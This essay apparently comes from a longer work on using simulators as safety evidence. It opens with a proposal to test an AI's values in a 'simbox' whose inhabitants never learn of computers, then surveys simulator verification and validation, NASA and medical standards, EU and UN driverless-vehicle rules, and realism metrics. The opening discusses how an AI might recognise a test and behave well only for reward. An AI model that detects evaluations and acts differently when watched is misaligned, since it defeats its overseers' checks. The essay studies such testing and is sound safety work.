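In 2022, Jacob Cannell proposed keeping an AI from recognizing that it is in a simulation by controlling everything it knows. *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes* describes a "simbox", a simulated world in which an AI grows up among other agents without ever learning that computers exist. The world might be historical, or a fantasy with magic in place of technology. Human judges would watch how the AI treats others as it gains power. In a final test, it might have to choose between ruling forever and giving up its life to bring everyone else back.

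Cannell saw that religion could spoil the test in the same way as recognition. An agent that expects a reward in the afterlife has a selfish reason to be kind. The designers would therefore have to keep such beliefs out of the world, or make the expected judgement depend on something unrelated to kindness.

He expected the simulated world to need little compute compared with the AI inside it. The simulator would fill in detail only where an agent was looking, so the compute needed would depend on the number of agents and hardly at all on the size of the world. The physics wouldn't have to match ours, because he thought intelligence and concern for others could develop under many different physical laws. If perfecting a design took $N$ training runs, developers could do them all in simboxes and then train the final version outside, making $N + 1$ runs in total.

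A sympathetic reviewer's biggest concern was that developers would lack the computing power to make the simulated world realistic enough. Generating scenery on demand doesn't create a society. A small village might be enough to show whether an AI is a psychopath, but not how it treats outsiders. An AI that grew up with few resources might also be less ambitious than it would be in our world.

Cannell replied that most of the computing would go into the agents' intelligence, and that developers would be training many agents in parallel anyway. These agents could share most of their stored knowledge, so a large population would need little extra computing. Simple characters could fill out the rest of the world, as they do in video games. He also saw no reason why testing an AI's values should require more realism than developing its intelligence. The reviewer remained sceptical that a reasonable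 population would need so little extra computing.

Cannell's argument is stronger for simulated scenery than for a simulated society. Simulators can leave out distant mountains without much risk, but Zhou and colleagues found that even capable language models are unrealistically agreeable when they play customers. An AI surrounded by such characters would face less of the conflict needed to test its values. Agents that share most of their knowledge may also be too similar to represent a diverse society.

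The released system would also differ from the systems tested. Cannell's plan tests designs, and the final version would learn about our world, including computers and simulations, for the first time outside the simbox. Its good behaviour would have to survive that change. Current language models learn from vast amounts of human writing before anyone tests them, so developers would have to train a new system from scratch to give it the ignorance that a simbox requires.

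## Who decides that a simulator is good enough, and on what evidence?

Before a simulated test can count as safety evidence, someone has to decide that the simulator is good enough, and often that is the company whose product is being tested. Engineers in medicine and spaceflight have made such judgements for decades, and European rules for driverless vehicles now require much the same evidence.

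### Checking the code, the match with reality and the uncertainty

Verification checks that a program solves its own equations correctly. For the car that brakes from 50 km/h and slows by 7 metres per second every second, the exact stopping distance is 13.8 metres. A simple program that moves the car in steps of 0.1 seconds, using the speed at the start of each step, gives 14.5 metres. Steps of 0.05 seconds give 14.1 metres, and steps of 0.025 seconds give just under 14. The answer approaches the exact one as the steps shrink, so the error comes from the step length, and the engineer can make the error as small as necessary by shortening the steps. If the answer settled at 15 metres instead, the program would have a bug.

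Validation compares the program's results with reality. On a wet road, the car slows half as quickly and needs 27.6 metres to stop. A program that assumes a dry road gives the wrong distance, however carefully anyone checks its code.

Engineers must also allow for inputs they don't know exactly. If they know the braking strength only to within 0.5 metres per second squared, the stopping distance on the dry road could be anywhere from 12.9 to 14.8 metres, so a simulated car that stops half a metre short of a pedestrian hasn't clearly passed. This is called epistemic uncertainty, and more measurements of the brakes would reduce it. Pedestrians also walk at different speeds, and the test has to include that variation, called aleatory uncertainty, because more measurements can't remove it.

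Nearly all the evidence for a learned video simulator has to come from validation. Engineers can verify that the software runs the neural network correctly, but the network has no explicit equation for tyre friction to compare with an exact solution.

### More evidence when more depends on the model

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers wrote its V&V 40 standard (2018) for computer models of medical devices. Users first state the question they want to answer and the model's role in answering it (the "context of use"). They then judge how much the decision depends on the model compared with other evidence, and how much harm a wrong decision could do. The greater the dependence and potential harm combined, the more verification and validation the model needs, and the more closely the validation tests should resemble the intended use.

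Suppose a carmaker uses a braking simulator only to suggest cases for a test track. Rough agreement with reality may be enough, because the carmaker judges the brakes by the track results. If the carmaker drops the track tests and relies on the simulator, a collision that the simulator misses can happen on the road. The carmaker then needs much stronger evidence that the same simulator is accurate.

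NASA published its own standard, NASA-STD-7009, in 2008, five years after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. During Columbia's last flight, engineers used a model called Crater to estimate the damage from a piece of foam that had struck the wing. The foam was hundreds of times larger than the debris used to calibrate the model. Crater predicted deep damage, but the engineers discounted the result, partly because the model was known to overestimate damage from small debris, which was a poor guide to how it would perform on a piece this large.

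NASA's standard also takes into account how much a decision depends on the model and the consequences of a mistake. Analysts grade the model from 0 to 4 on factors such as validation, input data quality and history of use, and report the grades to the decision-maker. Neither standard sets a level of accuracy that every model must reach, so someone still has to decide what is enough for each use.

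### What EU law asks of a driving simulator

In the EU, the manufacturer of a driverless vehicle largely decides whether its simulator is good enough. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of automated driving systems and includes a part on the credibility of virtual tests. That part explicitly allows reduced simulations, in which modellers ignore irrelevant aspects of reality on the assumption that this doesn't significantly affect the intended use.

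Manufacturers have to support that assumption. Their main tasks are to:

1. State the purpose of the tests, the level of fidelity they require and the simulator's known limitations.
2. Assess how much harm an error could do and how strongly the simulated results influence the driving system. This determines whether a full credibility assessment is necessary, optional at the assessor's discretion, or unnecessary.
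3. Check the code, estimate numerical errors and find out which inputs affect the results most.
4. Compare simulated and real results, for example on detection rates, speeds, time to collision or the moment when the car starts to brake.
5. Estimate the uncertainty in the results and add a safety margin where necessary.
6. Record all this in a "simulation handbook" and keep every version of the simulator that produced data for approval.

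The regulation doesn't specify how closely simulation and reality must agree. The manufacturer sets the threshold, argues that it is acceptable for the purpose, and chooses the scenarios for validating the simulator. The approval authority must assess the documents, but it can choose whether to carry out physical tests to check the complete simulator.

Manufacturers may also validate the sensor model, the vehicle model and the surroundings separately, because checking the integrated system is only one of several options. Separate checks could miss failures that occur only when two conditions combine, such as the wet road and slow perception in the braking car example. The regulation suggests comparing different modelling approaches to estimate the error from modelling assumptions, but this comparison would miss a mistake that all the models share, such as leaving out tyre forces.

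The main protection is that manufacturers can't get approval through simulation alone. The authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of track and road tests, including, where relevant, a pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h and a cyclist crossing at 15 km/h. The authority chooses the combinations of speed, target position and other parameters, so the manufacturer can't pick only favourable cases. These tests may expose a gross error in the simulator, but the minimum set is far too small to confirm a very low failure rate.

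These credibility rules are in force. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) left them unchanged in March 2026 when it added requirements for automated valet parking. Until then, driverless vehicles could enter the EU market only under a scheme limited to 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year. The European Commission is starting to lift that limit with valet parking, where the cars may drive no faster than 30 km/h.

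### The UN rules in late 2026

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle forum also includes countries such as Japan and the United States, has prepared two texts on automated driving. One is a UN Regulation under a 1958 agreement, whose members recognise approvals granted under its rules. The other is a global technical regulation, which each country writes into its own law. A Japanese delegate explained in a session report in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) that both rely more on a company's safety management, monitoring after release and safety case than on strict pass-or-fail tests. A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

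Simulated results can form part of that evidence. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must ensure their virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria. The global text combines virtual, track and road testing, according to the summary in UNECE's *ADS* (2026). A June amendment proposed that manufacturers also document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain, meaning the set of programs that run a virtual test.

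The forum adopted the UN Regulation on 24 June 2026, as reported in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), but it isn't in force yet. The United Nations (2026) still calls it a draft in a formal notice dated 30 July. It will take effect unless more than one-fifth of the member countries object by the end of January 2027.

The global technical regulation doesn't bind drivers or carmakers directly either. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, explains in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that a successful vote establishes the text, and each country is then expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of it. A country that decides it can't do so has to explain why. In the meantime, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle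 regulation.

Much will depend on how authorities interpret words such as "credible". UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) is meant to explain what evidence manufacturers should provide and help authorities apply both texts consistently. It was still a draft when UNECE scheduled it for discussion in September.

### One company's realism score

Waabi, a company that develops self-driving trucks, proposes in *Simulator realism* (Urtasun, 2025) to measure a simulator's realism by how closely the driving system's behaviour in it matches its behaviour on the road in exactly the same situation. The pictures don't have to look good to a person.

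Urtasun, who founded Waabi, rejects the common practice of comparing overall statistics, such as how often a vehicle brakes hard. Those can match for the wrong reasons. The simulated truck might brake for pedestrians who aren't there, while the real one brakes for pieces of tyre on a motorway. Waabi instead reconstructs individual real drives in its simulator, including the weather, the road and the behaviour of other vehicles. The same version of the driving software then drives through the reconstruction in a closed loop, typically for tens of seconds, and the company compares the two paths:

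$$\text{realism score} = (1 - \text{average relative distance}) \times 100.$$

Waabi reports a score of 99.7% for how closely its simulator matches real driving. Urtasun calls this "irrefutable evidence" that the simulator reproduces real driving, which is too strong a claim because the account doesn't give the number of paired drives or say what the remaining 0.3% is a percentage of. If it is a percentage of the distance travelled, the average difference for a truck that covers 556 metres in 20 seconds at 100 km/h is about 1.7 metres, which could separate a near miss from a collision.

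An average can also hide a few serious disagreements. If 997 out of 1,000 paired drives matched perfectly and three scored zero, the overall score would be 99.7%, even if those three were the only dangerous ones. The five examples Waabi published scored between 99.0% and 99.8%, but all are ordinary manoeuvres, such as changing lanes for merging traffic, so they show little about how the simulator handles an emergency.

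Still, the paired approach is better than judging a simulator by how its images look, and the same pairs could be used to correct simulated results. Waabi has also published more quantitative evidence than Waymo, whose announcement of its world model contained no benchmark results. An outside assessor would need the difference for each pair in Waabi's tests, particularly the largest differences, and a separate count of drives in which the safety verdict changed.

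### No benchmark settles the question for world models

A public benchmark could give assessors evidence that doesn't come from the vendor. In a July 2026 brief for Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), Zhang and colleagues conclude that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model for safety-critical use.

The benchmarks reviewed measure quite different things. VBench scores the visual quality of generated video, how well it fits the prompt and how smoothly it moves. VideoPhy and PhyGenBench test common-sense physics. WorldArena comes closer to a tester's needs because it also examines how useful a model is for training and testing robots. But leading models still break basic physical rules, and a model can score highly even if it reasons poorly about physics or copes badly when conditions change.

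The brief was not written by people hostile to the technology. Fei-Fei Li, a co-author, heads World Labs, which builds world models, and the institute has received money from Nvidia and Google. The brief discloses both facts.

Zhang and colleagues also explain why buyers find it hard to check a simulator themselves. A city buying a self-driving shuttle needs to know how the shuttle handles rare and dangerous situations. The best simulator for this often belongs to the vendor, because it relies on private details of the shuttle's sensors and known faults. The city may be unable to tell a robust shuttle from one that does well only under conditions the vendor selected.

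They therefore want both the evaluator and the test conditions to be chosen independently. EU law provides some of this independence by having the authority choose the parameters for physical tests, but it lets the manufacturer choose the scenarios for validating the simulator. Zhang and colleagues recommend that the US standards agency NIST develop shared evaluation methods and that sector regulators define the relevant operating conditions. Until such methods mature, they want regulators to keep requiring rigorous field tests.

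### What failures on the road can add

Approval can't be the last check, because people will use the system in situations that nobody tested. DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), a Chinese trade column on why world models struggle with roadworks, describes two recalls by Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in the United States. In May 2026, Waymo recalled about 3,800 vehicles because some might not avoid flooded stretches of road. In late June, it recalled 3,871 because some might enter closed construction zones on high-speed roads and keep driving fast.

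The column warns against treating the recalls simply as a defect of world models, and the recalls don't show that simulation caused either fault. Waymo may well have simulated flooding and roadworks, since both are familiar hazards. But even a familiar hazard can combine with the car's speed, other traffic and temporary signs in a way nobody tested.

The construction-zone recall describes two possible faults. A car might fail to recognise that the zone is closed, or it might wrongly prioritise avoiding another hazard. The two faults look the same from outside, but testers would need different simulations to reproduce them. The first is a perception fault, so the simulator has to generate realistic sensor data. A reduced simulator that tells the software where the barriers are would hide it. The second is a planning fault, which a list of objects and positions might reproduce if the list includes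 the competing hazard.

When a self-driving car enters a closed zone, engineers can learn which part of their testing failed by recreating the incident in the simulator they used before release and running the same software version. If the simulated car also enters the zone, the simulator could have revealed the fault, and the testers had probably not tried that situation. If the simulated car stops at the barrier, the simulator may be leaving out something important, and any other tests the software passed because of that omission are in doubt too. Chance can also affect the result, so engineers should repeat the run several times.

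They can then vary the speed, the layout of the cones and the traffic alongside to see whether a repair works beyond the original incident. They also need to rerun the older tests. DoNews describes research by Tsinghua University and the University of Michigan on a "seesaw effect", in which training made a driving model safer in some scenarios and less safe in others. For example, a car that has learned to avoid every cone might brake hard for one lying harmlessly on the shoulder.

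EU law requires manufacturers to supply some of the evidence for this kind of feedback. They must report safety-critical events without delay and send the approval authority an annual report showing that performance on the road is consistent with the assessment made before the vehicle went on sale. If the two are inconsistent, the simulator used in that assessment is one of the things to check.
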